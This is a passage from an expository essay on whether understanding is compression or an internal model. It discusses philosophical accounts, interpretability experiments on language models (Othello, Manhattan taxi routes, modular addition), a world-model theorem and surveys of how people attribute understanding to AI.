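This requirement excludes some neural networks. Achille and Soatto show that a standard feed-forward network, in which signals pass once through a fixed series of layers, cannot encode the concept of an even number, because it can divide its inputs into only finitely many regions and even and odd numbers alternate forever. Networks that can repeat a step have no such limit in principle, though Achille and Soatto thought the training methods of 2022 could not make full use of this. For comparison, they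 use a learner that E. M. Gold described in 1967. It works through a list of candidate programs and adopts the first that fits the data so far. If the list is ordered from shortest to longest, this learner always chooses the best compression in the list.

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) turned the identity claim into a philosophical account of human understanding. In his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. She needs both the description and a process for unpacking it. A logician usually cannot recite a long proof, but can rebuild it from a few central ideas and a general knowledge of how proofs work. Wilkenfeld contrasts this with a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for an exam and could not have continued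 if he had forgotten one step.

Suppose 22 noisy measurements roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial that fits them closely may be a shorter description than the quadratic together with 22 separate errors. Wilkenfeld accepts the awkward consequence that the polynomial then gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those measurements. The quadratic is better for anyone who wants to predict the next measurement.

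### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

The history of astronomy is the standard example of how compression and understanding can grow together. For two decades, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets more precisely than anyone before him. Johannes Kepler found three laws in these records. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it, according to a fixed mathematical relation.

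An example with invented figures shows how much this can reduce the number of bits. Suppose a table gives a planet's position on 7,000 nights, as two angles of 15 bits each, which makes 210,000 bits. Suppose also that a program for Kepler's laws takes 5,000 bits. The orbits of the planet and the Earth need six numbers each, which makes 360 bits at 30 bits per number. If each calculated angle needs a 2-bit correction, the corrections add 28,000 bits. The total is about 33,000 bits, less than a sixth of the table, and most of those bits correct small errors. The program can also calculate the planet's position on nights that aren't in the table.

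Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation would compress this table little further, but they help more when the data include other phenomena. By Kepler's third law, a³/T² is the same for every planet, where a is half the longest diameter of the orbit and T is the time the planet takes to complete it. The ratio is 1 if we measure a in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and T in years. In the same units, Jupiter's moons share a ratio of about 1/1,047, which Kepler's laws don't explain. In Newton's theory, the ratio is proportional to the mass of the central body, and Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. The theory also covers comets and tides, and given the Earth's mass and radius, it yields the 9.8 in the formula for falling objects.

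### Compression as a result of understanding

In *Why We Care About Understanding* (September 2026), Queloz and Beckmann reject the claim that understanding is compression but maintain that the two are connected. On their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has an internal model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress data from the domain. Understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, is more accurate and applies to more data. Kepler's grasp of the orbits let him predict positions, so he did not need to store them. Queloz and Beckmann therefore see compression as a result of understanding, and call it the "representational shadow" of understanding. *Compressing Graphs* similarly combines structure with brevity by treating what a person understands as a compressible graph, a set of points joined by links.

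Queloz and Beckmann state the aim of forming a model as

minimise L(D_future | M) + λ L(M).

The first term measures how surprising future data will be under the model, and the second measures the model's length. The weight λ sets how much simplicity matters. Suppose one model is 200 bits long and leaves 1,000 bits of surprise, while another is 900 bits long and leaves 400. With λ = 1 the totals are 1,200 and 1,300, so the shorter model is better. With λ = ½ they are 1,100 and 850, so the longer model is better. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a physicist looking for a single law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying a particular culture may set it lower. Nobody has future data, so learners have to use past data and risk fitting accidental patterns in it. With the 22 measurements, for example, the polynomial is better only if no more data will come.

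Queloz and Beckmann use the same formula to explain why people prize simple theories. People have limited memories and need models they can work with in their heads. They also need to teach what they know and show others that they can be trusted, as a doctor does when she explains a diagnosis in a few minutes. These needs all favour short models. Training a neural network only for accuracy puts much less pressure on it to keep its model short, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to arrive at "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. They give large climate models as another example.

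Developers now train language models to explain their answers, which pressures the models to demonstrate understanding. But this pressure acts on the explanations, so a network can learn to produce clear ones without the calculation behind its answers becoming any simpler.

### Four hard cases

A zip program shrinks a novel by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones and giving common letters short codes. It does not understand the plot. Queloz and Beckmann argue that it has still picked up real patterns, though only in the sequence of characters. Delétang and colleagues made these patterns visible by using gzip to generate data. They measured how many bits each possible next byte added to the compressed file, and gave a byte that added b bits a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. When they used gzip to continue the rows of a photograph, the result was mostly noise.

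Wilkenfeld instead answers the zip file objection by arguing that understanding is a state of persons and that only compression a person could use counts. A computer can store a proof well as patterns of symbols, but few people could remember a proof that way. This requirement excludes the zip file, but it also means the definition hardly applies to machines.

Queloz and Beckmann's stenographer is a harder case, because the data are about the planets. The stenographer copies Brahe's tables in shorthand, which makes the book much shorter, but learns no astronomy. A defender of the identity claim could answer that Kepler compressed the tables more and therefore understood more. But on a table of only 100 nights, or 3,000 bits, the 5,000-bit program for Kepler's laws is longer than the data, so the shorthand compresses the table more. Kepler's understanding of the planets surely does not depend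 on the length of the table.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that we have to ask which structure a compression exploits. The shorthand exploits regularities in Brahe's notation and gives no forecast for Venus. If somebody rewrote the tables in a different notation, the shorthand might become useless, but Kepler's laws would still hold. This answer is convincing, but it gives up what made the identity claim attractive, which was that counting bits would settle what a system understands.

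In the next case, greater simplicity seems to reduce understanding. Logicians normally use several connectives, including "and", "or", "not" and "if". A single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). "A if and only if B" becomes (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)). The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that this system is more unified than the usual one but much harder to understand.

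For Wilkenfeld, most people could only memorise such formulas, so they have not compressed anything. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the stroke shortens the model but lengthens everything people express with it, so the total length increases. They add that discovering that one connective is enough was a real advance in understanding logic itself. Their point about the total is weaker than it looks, because a few short definitions translate between the two systems, and by the invariance result the shortest descriptions therefore differ by at most a small constant. The large difference is in how much work a person has to do to follow the formulas, which is not measured in bits.

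The last case is understanding that cannot be stated as a theory. A chess grandmaster or a wise judge may see what to do but be unable to explain how. Queloz and Beckmann reply that an internal model need not be in words, and that success in new situations is evidence of compression, because the judge cannot have stored situations she has never met. The second reply does not rule out a system that stores every past case in full and treats each new case like the most similar old one. Such a system would often succeed with new cases without having compressed any old ones. A defender could say that the system's way of judging similarity is itself a compact model, but they would need to show that it is compact.

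### Language models as compressors

Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI, argues that compressing text well enough requires understanding what the text is about. To predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, a model must have followed the clues, lies and motives. Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data, using arithmetic coding on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. The table gives the size of the compressed data as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for pictures and sound.

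| Compressor | Text | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |

The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for pictures and 16.4% for speech, which would make Chinchilla's lead larger. The model could adapt to pictures and speech because it used the earlier part of each 2,048-byte piece to predict the rest. This shows a general skill at finding regularities, but not that the model represented what was in the photographs. Its continuations of the photographs' rows were less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent.

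Including the model's size changes the ranking. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so its total for one gigabyte of text is about 140 times the size of the original. It would have to compress roughly 580 gigabytes of similar text before its total fell below gzip's. A network with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, compressed the text to 17.7% of its original size, counting the network itself, but it made pictures and speech larger. By the two-part count on that gigabyte, the small network understood Wikipedia better than Chinchilla did, which few people would accept.

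Another way to measure the description length is to have the sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it in the same way as the data arrive. The code then has to include the training program but not the weights, which the receiver can work out. A network with billions of weights may therefore have quite a short description. However, this method takes an enormous amount of computing, since both sides have to train the network.

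Later work limits the result for sound. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to music, bird recordings and speech, and FLAC compressed the recordings better in nearly all cases. It shrank 8-bit bird recordings about sixfold, compared with fourfold for the language model. The language model did better on one set of 8-bit speech recordings, where FLAC saved no space, and on one set of 8-bit music. A model with 13 billion weights did hardly better than one with 7 billion. A model that compresses text well evidently does not compress every kind of data well.

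### How people and models group things

If understanding is compression, the best compressors should also have the best concepts. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

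For each model, the researchers grouped words that the model represents with similar lists of numbers. The groups matched the human categories fairly well, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT, a much older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. Agreement about which items are most typical of a category was much weaker. For most models, the correlation between human typicality ratings and the similarity of an item's numbers to those of its category was below 0.2.

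Shani and colleagues then scored each grouping by adding two quantities. The first is the number of bits an item's group reveals about which item it is. Sorting eight items into two groups of four reveals one bit, and sorting them into four pairs reveals two. The second is how widely the items in a group are spread around its centre. A low total means a few compact groups cover all the items. The models' groups always had lower totals than the human categories, and the researchers concluded that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

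The comparison favours the models, however. Spread is measured between the models' own lists of numbers, and the sorting method looks for groups with a small spread. Human categories were not chosen for that purpose, so they were very unlikely to score better. Shani and colleagues also report no correlation between the total and results on MMLU, a broad benchmark of knowledge, but the two coefficients they give are −0.20 and 0.51, so this is weak evidence either way. The low agreement about typical members does not depend on the scoring formula, so it is better evidence that a system can sort words much as people do without representing what makes a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. But it covers only the models whose internal numbers were available, which excluded leading ones such as GPT-5 and Claude.

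## Understanding as an internal model of the subject

Model-based definitions of understanding require a system to have and use an internal model, a part of the system whose structure matches that of the subject. Compression is a less direct test, because the length of a compressed table of planetary positions does not show whether the compression exploits how the planets move or only how an astronomer writes numbers. Whether a neural network has and uses such a model is partly an experimental question, because researchers can read and change every number inside it.

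### Freeborn's four conditions

The definition that Freeborn proposed in April 2026 concerns a system S, a target T and one property p of the target, such as the position of Mars on a given night. S understands p to the extent that

1. S contains a part M that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T,
2. M tracks p systematically without memorising it,
3. stable links connect the terms of M to those of T, and
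4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

An adequate model is good enough for its purpose, so it can leave things out or even get them wrong. Freeborn gives the example of a student who describes a sample of radioactive barium with the equation dN/dt = −λN, where N is the number of undecayed nuclei and λ is a constant. The equation ignores the fact that real nuclei decay at random moments. But its structure matches the sample's, because in both the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. Freeborn calls this structural understanding. He also describes stronger kinds that his definition does not require, such as causal understanding, for which the model would have to predict the results of interventions.

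An examiner tests for memorising by changing features that should not affect p and checking that the predictions stay about the same. For example, a network that recognises cats should still recognise them when the lighting changes. Freeborn also expects the model's description length not to grow in proportion to the number of training examples, which rules out the table of falling distances.

The links determine what the model is about. The formula ½gt² could equally describe a car that accelerates steadily from rest. It describes a falling stone only if something connects t to a clock and the result to the distance fallen. Freeborn requires these links to be in place before anyone uses the system and to work automatically, since otherwise an observer could count any wrong answer as correct by reinterpreting it. The system that understands is therefore usually the network together with the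 software that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs.

The last condition excludes cases in which an investigator, rather than the system, derives the answer. One of Freeborn's own examples shows how much this depends on where the system ends. He trained a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers on the function

F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.49.

F is zero on the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. It is negative inside the torus and positive everywhere else, including in the hole. The training data gave the value of F at 262,144 points and contained nothing about holes. After training, the points where the network's output was zero formed a single closed surface with exactly one hole. The network built this surface from flat pieces that fitted together into the right overall shape. Freeborn concludes that the system understands the number of holes.

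However, the network itself returns only values of F. A separate program found the surface, and a further calculation counted the hole. Freeborn describes the surface-finding program as the investigator's tool in one place and as part of the system in another. His last condition holds only if the program is part of the system.

### Four tests of an internal model

In 2016 the computer scientist Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues defined understanding as building and using a model of a phenomenon's causal and other relations. This definition is stricter than Freeborn's because it includes causes and covers the whole phenomenon instead of one property. Understanding is perfect if the model captures every relation, both among the phenomenon's parts and between the phenomenon and other things. Someone who knows what a logic gate does in a circuit, but not how the transistors inside it work, understands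 only its relations to other things.

Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding*, proposed four tests for such a model. A system that understands a phenomenon should be able to predict it, achieve goals that involve it, explain it, and re-create it, which means producing a model that leaves no part of it unexplained. Their example is a circuit that adds three bits, with delays built into some of the wires. Some prediction questions go from the inputs to the outputs, while others go backwards and may have several answers. If an AND gate outputs 1, both its inputs must have been 1, but if it outputs 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs. In a goal test, the system might have to make one output 1 before the tenth time step while controlling only two of the three inputs, so it has to work backwards from the goal through the gates and delays.

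All four tests measure abilities, so they give only indirect evidence of a model. Bieger and Thórisson acknowledge that a system with an accurate model could fail because it reasons badly, and another system could pass by recall. Looking inside the system can help with both problems.

### A board inside a network

The best-known attempt to look for an internal model inside a machine uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

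*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model nearly always predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had withheld from training. Withholding that opening excluded a quarter of all possible games.

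The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts the state of each square from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. The best probes got only 1.7% of squares wrong. Freeborn notes that similar probes failed on an untrained network, so the information came from training. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did badly at first. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that they worked almost perfectly when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". The success of linear probes is stronger evidence that the board state is already present in the activations, because a more complicated probe might compute it itself.

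One objection is that a network can contain information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations during a game so that the probe read a different board, for example with one disc flipped, and left the list of moves as it was. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game can produce, where memorised games would be no help. This shows that the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

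Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

### The impossible map of Manhattan

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a program has an internal model of a game if almost any move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

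For a more realistic test, they trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed the start, the destination and the turns in between, such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from random walks.

Vafa and colleagues judged the networks by two measures. The compression score uses pairs of routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, and the score is the share of cases in which the network accepts the same ones after both. The distinction scores use pairs that differ in current intersection or destination, where some continuations are possible after only one of the routes. Recall is the share of these differences that the network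 reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences in the network's output that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with variation | nearly 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding false streets only when a route could not fit the real ones. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. The shortest-route network produced valid routes 99% of the time without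 detours, 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

On the same measures, an Othello network trained on computer-generated games did well, while one trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Good players avoid most of the legal moves, so their games may reveal less about the rules.

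In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disputed the conclusion about the random-walk network. From its activations, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To check whether the network used this information, they placed a taxi one move from its destination and changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to another intersection, from which a different move led to the destination. The network chose the move that suited the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and none when they changed nothing. They found that the network also represented streets. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, when they inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than that of any other.

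On their account, the network represents the map well but sometimes fails to track its current position. Its representations of the intersections overlap, and on long trips the signal for the current position can become so weak that the signal for another intersection overrides it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. For the trips used to draw the impossible map, the shortest route was typically 32 moves long, compared with 9 in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. A compression score of 0.69 is still far from perfect, so this correction does not fix every failure.

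The two papers partly address different questions. Vafa and colleagues use an ability-based standard, counting a map as recovered if the network accepts exactly the legal routes, while Beckmann and colleagues look for a map inside the network. By Freeborn's conditions, the random-walk network seems to understand the streets on ordinary trips, but it cannot reliably derive the next legal turn on unusual ones. There is less to dispute about the networks trained on shortest routes, because Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections in them with the same accuracy.

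Their study also shows why interventions are necessary. A linear readout recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the random-walk network, but the researchers did not show that the network used these coordinates. They showed that it used a separate "compass" for the direction of the destination by removing the compass, which left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

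### Planets without gravity

A network can also model one property of its target well and another poorly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three co-authors tested a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately. They gave it a small amount of data about a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and observed its predictions for other cases. Many laws fit a few data points, so these predictions reveal which kind of law the network tends to follow. If its orbit predictions rested on Newton's law, a little data should have been enough for it to predict that doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. Instead, a program that searched for a formula to fit the network's predicted forces found a nonsensical one.

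The network may still have had a model of the orbits, as Kepler did without Newton's law. But lacking the law limits what the network can do, since in the same paper, networks that scored better on this kind of test also did better when researchers retrained them for new tasks that depended on the underlying laws.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and links the kind of model a network learns to its inductive biases, the assumptions that its design and training favour. Freeborn's work on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars also suggests that these assumptions matter. A network that fitted the planet's apparent position directly to the date learned no orbit. When Freeborn built in an elliptical orbit, which Kepler had had to discover, the system found an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern 0.093, and a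 period of 687.05 days.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding by the kind of connection a network has formed. One level, conceptual understanding, connects the different ways one thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, researchers found a direction in activation space, called a feature, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

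At the next level, understanding of the state of the world, the network connects features into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. These facts can change while the network is running, as facts about the Othello board do.

At the level of principled understanding, one rule connects many facts. An example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network soon got all the training examples right but did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a late change that researchers call grokking.

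The researchers worked out the method the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle with 113 steps, so that adding numbers means adding angles, and going past 112 leads back to 0. It then gives each possible answer c a score. In simplified form, the score is the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k, which set how many times the numbers go round the circle. Each term is 1 for the correct answer. One value of k would not separate the answers well. With k = 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998. With k = 2, so do 69 and 70, but with k = 1 these two score almost −1. Only the right answer scores highly for every k.

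Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different stages and found that it first memorised the examples, then gradually formed the general method, and finally removed the memorised answers. The sharp rise came in the last stage. It also depended on a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Freeborn trained a similar network on 60% of the 12,769 possible sums and got the same late rise.

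### Many mechanisms at once

Larger models rarely rely on a single, simple method. Beckmann and Queloz report that when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, another finds that it ends in 5, and a third finds that it ends in 95. Together they give 95. Mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found one that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion is implausible, such as "some apples are institutions".

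Models also contain memorised material alongside these mechanisms. In another experiment, researchers removed weights that seemed to matter only in a few specific cases. The model became much worse at reciting text but kept most of its ability to reason logically. Beckmann and Queloz call this combination of principles and shortcuts a "motley mix". People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them in favour of a simpler, more general explanation.

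Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis generalises this picture. He argues that deep learning often produces real understanding, but that this understanding usually consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. The pieces may use variables that people would not choose, or follow regularities that hold only in the training data. A small change in the input can also move the network from one piece to another and abruptly change its answer. The addition network shows the difference between pieces and a principle. Its right answer to 55 + 71 was a reason to expect right answers to sums it had not seen only after it had moved from memorising to the general method.

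Freeborn attributes the fracturing to how networks are trained. Flexible networks can fit data piecemeal, and because training proceeds by small improvements, it often finds a piecemeal solution first. Once the errors are small, there is little pressure on the network to reorganise. The addition network did reorganise, but it was trained with a penalty for large weights, and its target followed a very simple rule.

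The hypothesis is plausible, but it is hard to test because it describes only what usually happens. Applying it is also risky. Judging by the taxi network's routes alone, anyone would have called its understanding of Manhattan fractured, but the network had a largely accurate map that it sometimes misread.

### Whether competence requires a model

Experiments on particular networks cannot show whether abilities require an internal model in general. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some do. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The theorem assumes that

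- the agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions,
- every state can be reached from every other,
- the agent does not act randomly, and
- for every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her, or a choice between such sequences. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every probability, with an error of at most

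|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.024 for 1,001. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

The proof uses goals that the agent can reach in either of two ways. Suppose a worn switch works 70% of the time. An observer offers the agent a choice between getting at most k successes in ten presses and getting more than k. An ideal agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 6, where the chance of more than six successes is still 65%. From k = 7 it picks "at most k", because the chance of seven or fewer successes is 62%. The observer can estimate the switch's success rate, about 0.7, from the value of k at which the agent's choice changes.

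The exception is agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action, which Richens and colleagues prove can perform perfectly and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Even far-sighted agents may contain little information about very rare events. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the models recovered from them was still low and fell as they mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to partially observed environments, and also requires less general competence.

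The theorem brings ability-based and model-based definitions closer together, because a wide enough ability guarantees that the agent contains the information in a model. The reverse does not hold, since an agent with a good model may plan badly. The theorem also holds however the agent stores the information. A lookup table with a good action for every history and goal would meet the conditions, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from it, but this does not show that the table understands.

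Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to choose actions. Showing that requires interventions like those on the Othello and taxi networks. They worry that such evidence may be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a changed representation already assumes that it has a causal model. The worry applies to a proof that starts from that assumption, but in the two experiments the researchers changed the representation and measured the networks' behavior, which could have stayed the same.

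## What everyday understanding may require beyond these definitions

A system could meet any of the definitions so far, and ordinary speakers might still refuse to say it understands. They could be mistaken, or the definition could have left out something the everyday word requires. Psychologists have studied what people base their judgment on when they say someone understands. Philosophers have argued that understanding also requires a connection between symbols and what they stand for, or a certain kind of experience, and most of the formal definitions include neither.

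### When people say that someone understands

Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, compared "understands why" with "knows why" in four online experiments with adults in the United States. In the first, 142 people read about Richard and some oddities in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explains. In one version, Richard has been told that relativity explains them but could not answer any follow-up questions. In another, he has learned a lot about both Mercury and relativity, but nobody has told him that they are connected. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Richard "knows" or "understands" why the orbit is odd. When he had only been told of the connection, they were clearly more willing to say that he knew than that he understood. When he had never made the connection, both ratings were very low.

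The second experiment followed a student, Edward, as he learned why the dinosaurs died out. On Monday he does not know. On Tuesday he hears that an asteroid was responsible, but cannot say how. Later he learns that debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing, and finally he can explain why other asteroids did not cause extinctions. The 99 participants gave higher ratings at each stage, but from Tuesday on, ratings were lower for understanding than for knowledge.

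Wilkenfeld and colleagues think that people demand this extra depth because they use the word "understand" to identify experts. To test this, they described eight people who accidentally lean on a keyboard and make an X appear on the screen, ranging from someone who knows almost nothing about computers to someone who has learned more about them than anyone else. The 65 participants rated these people's knowledge and understanding, and how useful each would be to consult. For questions about how to make an X appear, ratings of knowledge and of understanding predicted usefulness equally well, with correlations of about 0.86. For another technical computer problem, understanding predicted usefulness better than knowledge did, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.68. A fourth experiment, with 47 people, found a larger difference, 0.72 against 0.62, and showed that participants expected those who understand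 both to solve such problems and to give advice about them.

The researchers acknowledge that the correlations fit the proposal but do not prove it. In two of the four experiments, they excluded more people than they kept, in part for failing comprehension questions, so the results may describe careful readers better than the public. Still, the main finding appeared in all four experiments and with three different subjects.

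In everyday use, saying that someone understands something may imply that they can handle related problems too. The formal definitions don't imply this, because each fixes its target in advance as one set, one scope or one property, which is an advantage when testing a claim. But someone told that a machine "understands" a rule of tax law will probably expect it to be good at the rest of tax law too. That expectation is usually reasonable for a person, but it has to be checked for a machine.

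### When people say it of a machine

People have long credited machines with understanding on little evidence. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. It had no information about their lives beyond what they typed, yet some users felt it understood them.

The closest recent studies cover related capacities, such as knowing and reasoning, rather than understanding a subject. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues surveyed 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Some first watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the others watched no video. All then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far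 language models have each of 40 capacities. The average rating was 4.60 for cognitive capacities (such as remembering things), 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones (such as feeling tired).

The companion video raised cognitive ratings to 5.00, from 4.47 in the other three groups, and emotional ratings to 2.15, from 1.62. The machine and tool videos changed neither rating. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings, although the videos taken together did not change the ratings. A follow-up with 604 people in August 2025 found the same effect of the companion video, and also found that people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

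These results suggest that most people separate thinking from feeling when they judge a language model. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also treat beliefs about a model's experience as distinct from beliefs about its intelligence. TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT* reports that 67% of 300 people surveyed credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness. This is compatible with the results above, because "some degree" includes very little, and two thirds of people could answer above the minimum while the average stayed near the bottom of the scale. The February 2026 article *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a striking increase in how often the public credits AI systems with minds, so figures from 2024 may already be too low.

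None of these ratings shows whether people mean what they say literally. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open without believing that it has knowledge. Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous* describes a count of news stories in which the most common mental verb used for AI was "needs", with 661 uses, mostly in neutral phrases like "AI needs large amounts of data". "ChatGPT knows" appeared only 32 times, though journalists may write more cautiously than people talk.

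### How well people judge their own understanding

People also misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known experiments, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the same illusion in children and in experts.

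Part of the effect may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, someone who rates their understanding of a zipper highly may mean that they can use one. If so, their first rating accurately described their ability to use it. The everyday meaning of "understand" would still be an awkward standard, since the word covers both operating a thing and explaining it.

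Easy access to other people's knowledge also contributes to the illusion of understanding. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI, so the illusion may grow as answers become easier to get.

The experiments therefore give more reason to trust people's judgements about what understanding requires than their judgements about whether they themselves understand. People seem fairly consistent in expecting others to give an explanation that holds up under follow-up questions. They are much worse at telling whether they can do this themselves until they have to try.

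### The Chinese room, premise by premise

The most famous argument that no formal definition could be enough is in John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had built at Yale. These programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because the program had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

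Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes out are answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well. He understands the English but, he says, not a word of the Chinese.

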